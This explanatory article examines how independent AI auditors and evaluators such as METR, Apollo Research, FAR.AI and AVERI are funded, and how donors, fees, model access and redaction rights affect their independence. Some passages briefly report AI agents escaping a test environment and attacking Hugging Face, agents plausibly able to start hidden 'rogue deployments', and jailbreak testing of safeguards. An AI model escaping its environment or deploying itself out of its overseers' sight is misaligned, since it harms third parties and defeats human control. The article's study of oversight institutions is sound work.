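# Financial dependence of independent AI auditors on donors, grants and clients

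## Who audits AI developers, and why their income matters

An outside AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or the company behind it, by a separate organisation. The auditor compares its findings with a standard, a law or the company's own claims, and reports to the company, a regulator or the public. Much of the work consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure skill in fields such as hacking or biology, while others check whether the model lies or takes actions nobody asked for. An evaluator may also examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

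Most audits of the most capable general-purpose models are still voluntary. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, hold the data, the logs and the models themselves. They largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what reaches the public, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. An auditor therefore needs money or access, and often both, from the company it examines. The public relies on the auditor's findings, but the company with the most to lose from them can often withhold the money or access the auditor needs to continue its work.

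### One engagement from scope to publication

On November 5, 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donor-funded nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. For the assessment, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

An engagement starts with an agreement on scope. Here the main question was how much AI systems were speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, and METR also reviewed the chapter on that subject in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from evaluation groups, universities and policy institutes, developers and evaluators almost always settle such terms in confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Negotiating the scope gives a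 company its first chance to influence the outcome. If the contract is narrow enough, the auditor can honestly report that it found no problem in the part it examined. A company that is also paying for the work decides at this stage whom to hire and how much work to buy.

Developers also grant access to their models at their own discretion, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. As of January 2026, most evaluators had only what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which let them send a model inputs and read its outputs. They rarely got access more than a few weeks before a model's release.

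Access also includes conversations with staff, who will tell an auditor less if they fear for their jobs. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

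Then the auditor gathers and tests evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts this work by purpose. Assessors may check the developer's own evaluations, run tests of their own design, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. An outsider who only supplies expertise is closer to extra staff than to a check on the developer. METR's review of the risk report checked Anthropic's reasoning, and METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data.

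Money matters at this stage because it buys time and computing power. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and often get only days, and that they work with a fraction of the staff and computing budget of the developers' own teams. Some developers tightly limit the number of queries or change the model during the test. A hurried test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the model may behave worse than anything the testers saw.

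The company then reviews the draft. It can legitimately use this step to correct factual errors, add missing context and protect trade secrets or information that would help an attacker, but this is also when it can most directly change what readers learn. In the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Three weeks earlier, CNA had described a narrower right, covering information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore cannot check most of the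 evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk.

METR has been open about how its need for access to companies influences its work. It acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected an earlier exercise with several companies, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The effects extended to the exercise's design, which offered participants a "silent exit option", and to smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. METR also sent participants a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date, as notice and not as a request for approval. Auditors seldom admit this much, but the admission concerns process and is not evidence that METR reversed a conclusion to please anyone.

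METR has openly disagreed in print with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR was more critical of the earlier February edition, writing in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News reported that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, with METR so far alone at the top. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, while the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs the company's permission.

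### Internal, contracted and fully outside assessment

An older set of terms comes from audits of everyday algorithms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems or work close to the subject, classified audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. Internal teams carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with the company.

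Internal teams have the most access to a developer's systems but publish the least about them. One exception became public in 2018: Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Fully outside auditors have the least access and publish the most. ProPublica's journalists, for example, needed no one's permission to analyse a risk score that courts used to predict reoffending, and they showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

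Audits that AI developers commission are the most disputed. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. They published their method and results in full. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", critics objected in an open letter because the company had funded it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the audit firm ORCAA, then put the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement and was criticized for misrepresenting the results.

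People who write about frontier models use "third-party" more loosely than the 2022 definitions do, for any assessor outside the company, including one under contract. Under those definitions, METR's work at Anthropic would be second-party because METR has an agreement with the company. Readers can't tell from the label alone who paid for an audit or who could veto its publication.

Auditors who have no contract with a developer still depend on it. Developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and researchers who test a model uninvited risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Auditors who earn no fees from a developer usually also have the least material to examine.

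After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR said publicly that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, because it had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. It added that there was no formal expectation that its results would inform a decision to release a model, and that its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version that OpenAI released. METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and named the science of evaluation as its main priority.

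The distinction was fair, and it is a reason not to read too much into a developer's mention of outside testers. But Brundage and colleagues, a group that includes METR staff, count METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At that level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A broad sense of "auditor", covering any outside organisation that assesses an AI system or its developer, is more useful for discussing money, because a group that declines the title can lose a donor or a developer's cooperation just as easily as a firm that sells certificates.

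### Frontier evaluators and commercial audit firms

The groups that assess frontier models are few and small. METR focuses on autonomous capabilities, Apollo Research on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for looking inside a model. Governments also run their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Using public information, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff who focus on frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at roughly 15 to 20, while the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff.

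Later counts are less careful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, from October 2026, repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on artificial general intelligence. The safety figure is meant to cover AI safety work in general, yet it is lower than the January estimate of a few hundred for evaluation staff alone. Whatever the current number, demand will soon grow, because a law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will have to compete with the developers for qualified staff.

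Auditors of ordinary commercial AI work in a different market. They examine hiring software, credit and insurance models, online platforms and similar products, usually for bias, security or compliance with a particular law. Some of the demand comes from a New York City rule, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, that requires outside audits of automated hiring systems. The sellers include specialists and consultancies such as the "big four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes this business as "audits-as-a-service".

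The size of this market is harder to estimate. Costanza-Chock et al. listed 438 people at 189 organisations in 2022, but the list included regulators, advocates and academics as well as working auditors. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, only 56 had taken part in an audit.

The markets for auditing hiring software and evaluating frontier models differ more in the number of possible clients than in the technology. A firm that audits hiring software can lose one customer and look for another among thousands of employers and vendors. An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen companies to work with, and can examine each company's models only if that company grants access.

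### Independence and the sources of income

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, which means that nothing influences the auditor's judgement, from independence in appearance, which means that the auditor has no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt that judgement. An auditor can have either without the other, but outsiders can observe only the ties.

Accenture's position at Anthropic shows why the appearance of independence needs its own test. The consultancy was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, and Anthropic pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide noted that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may judge Claude honestly, and the firm is so large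 that one client's audit fee need not make it dependent. Outsiders still have grounds for doubt, because a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the fee. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially.

The money and other support come from a handful of places.

| Source | Who provides it | Example |
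|---|---|---|
| Donations | Foundations and individual donors | METR |
| Public money | Governments | UK AI Security Institute |
| Audit fees | The company under audit | Accenture's evaluation work for Anthropic |
| Fees for other services | The company under audit | Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic |
| In-kind support (help other than money) | Frontier developers | Computing credits and non-public access for METR |

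Audit fees usually follow the auditee-pays model, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its own auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, where it has a well-known weakness. Auditors who compete for a company's contracts have a reason to please it, and may be biased without realizing it. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), drew on audits in other industries and found clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Koivula and Tlaie, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), write that small assessors are especially exposed because one company's repeat contracts can make up much of their income. They add that some assessors may still own shares from a former job at a developer, or hope for a future job at one.

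A rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes only the crudest form of the problem. As Brundage and colleagues observe, an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable report. Concern about access can affect even an evaluator that takes no fee, so replacing client fees with donations removes the pressure to win the next contract but not the pressure to keep access.

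## Donations and public grants

Donations let an auditor examine a company without charging it, and the results normally go to the public rather than to the donor. METR gets almost all its funding from donations.

### Restrictions, renewal and reserves

Charities classify gifts by how much control the donor keeps over the money. They can spend an unrestricted gift on anything they do, including rent and lawyers, but can spend a restricted gift only on the project or purpose the donor named.

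An auditor needs unrestricted money for work it cannot foresee. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. No donor could have written that investigation into a grant agreement a year earlier, so an auditor with only restricted money would have had to ask a funder's permission or pass up the work.

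Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for AI models, publishes unusually specific figures on its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, including $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and $600,000 in July 2026 for computing. Two much larger grants, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, were not tied to a project. About nine-tenths of the money on that list therefore left Epoch free to decide how to spend it, though general support of this kind gives an organisation no control over whether the funder will give again.

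Large grants usually run for a set time, after which the auditor has to get them renewed or find another donor. Winning a grant from one donor can also discourage others from giving. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, appealed for donations on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it will do the most good. One reader replied that METR probably wasn't the right choice for individual donors in the movement, partly because its recent large grant suggested that it could raise money elsewhere.

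When a large grant ends, an auditor draws on its savings. At the end of 2024, METR had net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Around half of that spending was on pay, which is hard to cut without losing the people who do the evaluations.

Redwood's funding may have dropped more sharply. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on Substack, puts Redwood's revenue at $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and its 2024 expenses at $2.9 million. Redwood kept paying its researchers, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. The article does not establish why the money stopped. The drop may be harmless, because a charity that records a multi-year gift as income in the year it is promised will report very little in later years.

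The article is also a weak source for figures. It gives $336 million both as the amount Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety since 2017 and as the total of its grants to all causes since 2011. Until someone checks the amounts against the tax filings, Redwood's case is best read as an example of how a grant-funded evaluator's income can change.

### METR's donors

METR's first institutional-scale funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, roughly twice what it spent in 2024. The Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation belong to the initiative's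 funding group, but METR did not say which members paid for Canary.

According to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the grant was for METR and RAND to develop better evaluation methods, test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share their findings with policymakers. They aimed to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. METR focused on AI systems' ability to act autonomously, and RAND on misuse. RAND also put some of its own discretionary research money into related work, according to RAND's *Canary*. A grant with a defined purpose like this gives an evaluator more freedom than a contract for one report, but less than general support.

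METR reported revenue of $13.64 million on its US tax return for 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, an entry in a database of nonprofit tax filings. Contributions made up 99.7 percent of this revenue, and the remaining $36,120 was investment income. METR reported no income under programme services, the line where a charity enters fees for its work.

That zero is good evidence that METR did not charge companies for evaluations in 2024. It does not rule out a gift from a company, because the contributions figure is a single total that does not name donors. To rule out such gifts, outsiders must rely on METR's own statement that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", though it does use free model access from them. The database has only one year of METR's filings, so it cannot show how steady the income is.

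*MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile in Impala's commercial database of charities, lists three grants to METR for 2024. The largest was worth a little over $4.5 million, or about a third of that year's revenue. The three together come to no more than about $5 million, which leaves well over half of METR's contributions untraced. Impala names the grantors as the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but doesn't specify which of them made the largest grant. METR grew out of the first, and the other two pass on money from many donors, so identifying the grantor may not reveal who originally gave the money.

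METR now lists many supporters on its website. The foundations include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts. Individual donors include Dylan Field and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives money from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool gifts from many people, and through recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much of METR's budget each donor covers.

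METR may keep some details of its funding private by design. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that METR's staff sort into six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a small internal group. Donors often have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy, but the policy means that METR's list of supporters acknowledges them without providing a full financial record.

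In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). That is about five times its revenue for all of 2024. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, a directory entry, describes the sum as "funding commitments", so some of the money may arrive later or depend on conditions. If most of it arrives, losing any one donor would endanger METR far less than it would have two years ago.

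### Government grants and contracts

METR also names the UK AI Security Institute as a funder but does not give an amount. The institute is an unusual donor because it tests frontier models itself. It is also a partner of METR and was using METR's open-source software by 2024. Its funding gives METR no obvious reason to be lenient with Anthropic or OpenAI, but METR would be poorly placed to judge the quality of the institute's own tests.

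The European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays METR for advice on how to assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The payments come under a service contract rather than a grant, and METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. METR reported no income from services in 2024, so the payments probably began later, unless it recorded them under another heading.

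Public money creates a different conflict of interest from a client's fee. A regulator that takes METR's advice may come to expect companies to use tests like METR's, which would increase METR's influence and could bring it more work. METR's interest in this outcome is modest and does not favour any one developer. A government can also change its priorities after an election, and an auditor that had built a team around a public grant would then have to look for new funding, as it would after losing a foundation's support.

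### Gifts from company employees

METR once accepted money from people who worked at the companies it evaluates. In her fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The post has no visible date, but a reader's reply said the Audacious grant of October 2024 came "last year", which places the exchange in 2025.

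METR now bans gifts "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page. The ban was in place by September 15, 2026, when Infobae reported that METR took no money from the developers' employees, so METR tightened its rule at some point between 2025 and that date. Neither of the METR pages that state the ban gives a reason for the change.

One plausible reason is that METR now had enough money to be strict, so turning down an engineer's donation would hurt it much less than before. In 2025, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited to some degree whom METR could recruit. By September 2026, after the $71 million announcement, she was saying that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

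The earlier limits left considerable room to doubt METR's independence. Under a cap of just below half, METR could have relied on AI company employees for 40 percent of its income, and few organisations can lose that much without dismissing staff. Excluding senior decision-makers stopped the people who controlled access to models from also being donors. But junior employees often hold shares in their employer, and a damaging report could reduce their value.

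Barnes once worked at OpenAI and held equity in it, which she later sold to reduce any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work, as she explained in another forum comment. The sale took some time because OpenAI allowed sales only at intervals and would not let her give the shares away. In September 2021, while she waited, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of their value.

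The phrase "at the direction of" in the ban on METR's donation page appears to cover an employee who asks a charitable fund to send the money on their behalf. The wording does not mention former employees who kept their shares, or investors who never worked for a developer. The ban may also be hard to enforce. METR recommends that people give through the platform Every.org, which passes donations on in unrestricted batches. Unless the platform also passes on donors' names and employers, METR has to trust small donors to follow the rule.

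### AVERI's launch funding

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, accepts gifts that METR now refuses. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded it to promote independent audits of frontier developers. AVERI is a think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch on January 15, 2026, toward a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. At an even rate of spending, the $7.5 million would cover about fourteen months of that plan.

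AVERI's institutional funders included Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. AVERI had also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, though not from executives. Brundage defended those gifts by saying that such people "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. Employees who fund outside scrutiny of their own employer are indeed unlikely to want a whitewash. But they may still own shares, and AVERI has not published how much of its money came from them.

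The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that donated to AVERI, could gain if AVERI succeeds, particularly if audits come to use standards like the insurer's own. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer gave money because it saw audits as a useful way to check whether companies comply with standards it was writing. An insurer that covers AI products also wants reliable information about which ones are likely to fail, and AVERI wants insurers to take audits into account when they set prices.

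This is a smaller worry for a think tank than for an auditor, because AVERI doesn't usually issue findings about a named company. It does, however, influence the standards that auditors use. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that its staff had helped draft the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, and that AVERI wanted a more demanding "gold standard" for frontier audits. A donor who shaped that standard could affect every audit that followed it without speaking to an auditor. Nobody has shown that the AI Underwriting Company tried to do so.

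Brundage also wrote that no single donor provided a majority of AVERI's funding. That rules out complete dependence on one donor, but losing a donor who provides a third of the budget can still seriously harm an organization.

### Concentration and donors' stakes

Funding is more concentrated at some organisations than at others. Epoch lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, which include foundations such as Packard and Pew that work mostly on other subjects. But the organisations share some donors. Coefficient Giving supports both Epoch and AVERI, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both AVERI and METR. Infobae reported that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism. Having many donors may protect an auditor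 less if those donors talk to the same advisers and worry about the same risks, because they could all lose interest at once.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes 30 to 40 percent of all tracked AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving. The estimate covers AI safety research in general, most of which is not auditing, and it comes from the same passage as the doubtful $336 million figure. It is too weak to show how much frontier auditors depend on one funder.

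Some donors also have money in the companies under examination. The clearest candidate is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, an entry in the online database Longterm Wiki, records a 2025 gift from him through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He gave $120,000 outright and made a matching pledge of $428,000, which normally depends on what other donors give. According to the Substack article, Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. Lead investors normally receive shares, but the article does not give his current holdings.

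If that account is right, METR's rule bars an Anthropic engineer from giving $50 but may allow an early Anthropic investor to give half a million, even though the investor has far more at stake in the company's reputation. Even with the whole match, Tallinn's gift would equal about 4 percent of METR's revenue in 2024 and less than 1 percent of the $71 million announced in 2026. METR could lose it without much trouble, so the gift creates a problem of appearance more than one of dependence.

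The question also applies, on a larger scale, to Coefficient Giving. According to the Substack article, its main funder is Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, but it found no evidence that this influenced any grant.

According to the public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, employees who investigate grants must list family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can recommend disclosure, a separate reviewer or withdrawal from the decision. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The summary has no equivalent rule for the investments of the people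 whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, such as a donor's shares in an AI developer.

A donor who owns shares in an AI developer would benefit from a gentle report on that company or a harsh one on a rival. Some investors in Anthropic may also sincerely want strict audits of every developer, including Anthropic. A stake is a reason for disclosure, but it does not by itself predict which way a report would lean.

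### Whether donors influence the findings

Supporters of donation funding point out that a foundation, unlike a company that pays for its own audit, usually has no product under test. Its gift also pays for a year of work on many subjects, so it would be an expensive and clumsy way to change one conclusion.

METR's record fits this reply reasonably well. It has published findings that make AI look less alarming, even though donors who fear an AI catastrophe might be expected to reward alarming results. In one randomised trial, it found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors covering March to June, METR wrote that AI agents inside four large companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. It added that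 those agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. An evaluator trying only to frighten its donors into giving more would have had little reason to stress that limit.

SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices, may be a harder test. The Substack article says that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and that SaferAI has nevertheless marked Anthropic down three times, although the scores in the article show only two drops, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still consistently ranked first. The falling scores are some evidence against favouritism, but they can't show how SaferAI would have scored Anthropic if its main funder had no interest in the company.

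The reply is weaker on the choice of subject. The Audacious Project's money helped METR and RAND do more tests of dangerous capabilities, but an evaluator that wanted to study a frontier model's effect on lonely teenagers would have needed another donor. Donors can influence what is studied without pressuring any auditor, because they choose organisations whose concerns they already share. A researcher with an unfashionable question may never get the money to found an organisation whose independence could be examined.

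Donors don't appear to control METR closely, since it was willing to tell them its doubts about a central part of the original plan. In 2024, the stated aim of Canary was to make it possible to rigorously evaluate every new AI system before release. Two years later, METR told its donors that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned models than the usual focus on one model at its public launch. It still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, so it had not abandoned the earlier approach.

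Donor funding also gives auditors a reason to seek attention. METR's update highlighted media coverage, including a New York Times profile, and credited donors' generosity for its recent hiring. A nonprofit has to show supporters that its work matters, and a striking result does this better than a careful finding that little has changed. The need for renewed donations is therefore more likely to push an auditor towards results that people will notice, whereas client fees push it towards reassurance. METR's finding about the limits of rogue deployments shows that it can resist this pressure, but readers can't see which dull projects an evaluator decided not to start.

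## Fees, free model access and computing credits from AI companies

Many evaluators take money from the companies they examine. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that organisations that assess AI usually get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. An evaluator that works for free doesn't depend on fees, but its donors then pay for work that some very rich companies could easily afford. Whether or not they charge, evaluators need to use the developers' models, and heavy use is expensive.

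### What developers buy from outside testers

Before releasing a model, developers may bring in outsiders to test its capabilities or its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes adversarial testing, in which outsiders attack a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might try.

Brundage and colleagues note that several organisations test safeguards, including FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs. In a typical test, the tester tries to "jailbreak" a model by finding a prompt that makes it ignore its restrictions. A developer that buys such a test before release has good reason to want the tester to succeed, because it can fix the weakness before criminals find it. That incentive changes if the same result will appear in a public report.

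A company that pays for a certification audit wants to pass it. Some leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors to check them against SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two widely used information security standards. These audits are far more mature than AI-specific security checks, such as checks of how well a company protects the files that make up its model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may increase demand for outside testing. Companies that sign it must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026.

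### Price, confidentiality and the right to publish

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, says it generally asks for fair market value and refuses work if the fee depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments outside the evaluation contract from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a developer could reward a lenient report with a later grant for something else. Apollo staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

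Under a fixed-price contract, every extra day of testing costs the auditor money, so a fair price does not guarantee a thorough test. The auditor may not investigate an odd result that turns up late unless the client agrees to pay for more work.

Contracts can also determine who owns the tests and the data. FAR.AI sometimes assigns the intellectual property in its contract work to the client. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. A model trained on the test questions may later do well because it has seen them, which can ruin a test that the evaluator paid to build.

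Publication rights have caused conflict. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The companies' worry is valid, since technical details that are important for judging a model's risks can also be valuable to a competitor.

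Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, announced on November 16, 2026, is a rare case in which some of the terms are public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

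Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders therefore can't look up how those assessors earn their money.

### FAR.AI's consulting policy

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, does paid work for developers but limits how much it can earn from them. According to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them. Without these fees, donations given to make AI safer would pay part of a developer's testing bill. Nonprofits and public bodies get discounts, and FAR.AI may work free of charge for governments, standards bodies and nonprofits that share its aims.

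Combined income from for-profit developers can make up at most 10 percent of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. Money from charities that act on a developer's behalf also counts toward the cap, so a developer cannot get around it by paying through a foundation.

FAR.AI's policy caps revenue from "AI developers" but does not say whether that term includes companies that build critical applications with AI, which FAR.AI also works for. The policy does not mention free model use, so an evaluator with the same rule could comply with it and still rely heavily on developers for computing.

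FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, but the page containing this promise gives no figure. The page links to FAR.AI's tax returns for 2022 to 2024, but a charity's tax return can combine fees from companies with fees from governments. Without the figure, outsiders have to trust that FAR.AI has stayed under its own cap.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and it says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may hold back a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. FAR.AI says it will disclose when paid consulting has informed its research.

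These commitments protect work on models that are already public. FAR.AI says it will never sign an agreement that would jeopardise its ability to comment freely on such models. For unreleased models, it may accept nondisclosure agreements, which often prevent it from commenting on its results. FAR.AI could test a model again after release and publish any flaw it found, but it might not be free to reveal that the developer had known about the same flaw before releasing the model.

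FAR.AI's clients decide whether to act on its recommendations. FAR.AI may contact oversight bodies "when warranted", though nondisclosure agreements can limit what it reports publicly. In its work on unreleased models, it is therefore closer to a confidential adviser than to an auditor whose findings the public can use. HireVue similarly put ORCAA's audit of its hiring software behind a nondisclosure agreement. A cap on income reduces an auditor's need to please its clients but does not make private results public.

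### Apollo Research's investors and products

Apollo Research has gone further towards a commercial model. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January, in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC*, that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale.

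The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's early-stage (seed) funding round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Bryan Johnson. Apollo's announcement did not include the amount invested. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

Apollo raised the money to build products. A separate team is developing tools that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents, and Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of building or using agents. A frontier developer could therefore buy monitoring software from the company that evaluates its models. A large software contract might be worth more to Apollo than the evaluation, and a company as small as Apollo could come to rely on one big customer. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules, published two months before this announcement, do not mention product sales. They bar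 investment from companies that Apollo evaluates, but not from investors who own shares in those companies.

Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and who may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the first to hold such a seat, and Apollo will add another if the board grows to six. He can object if product sales start to compromise the evaluations, but the other two directors could overrule him in an ordinary vote.

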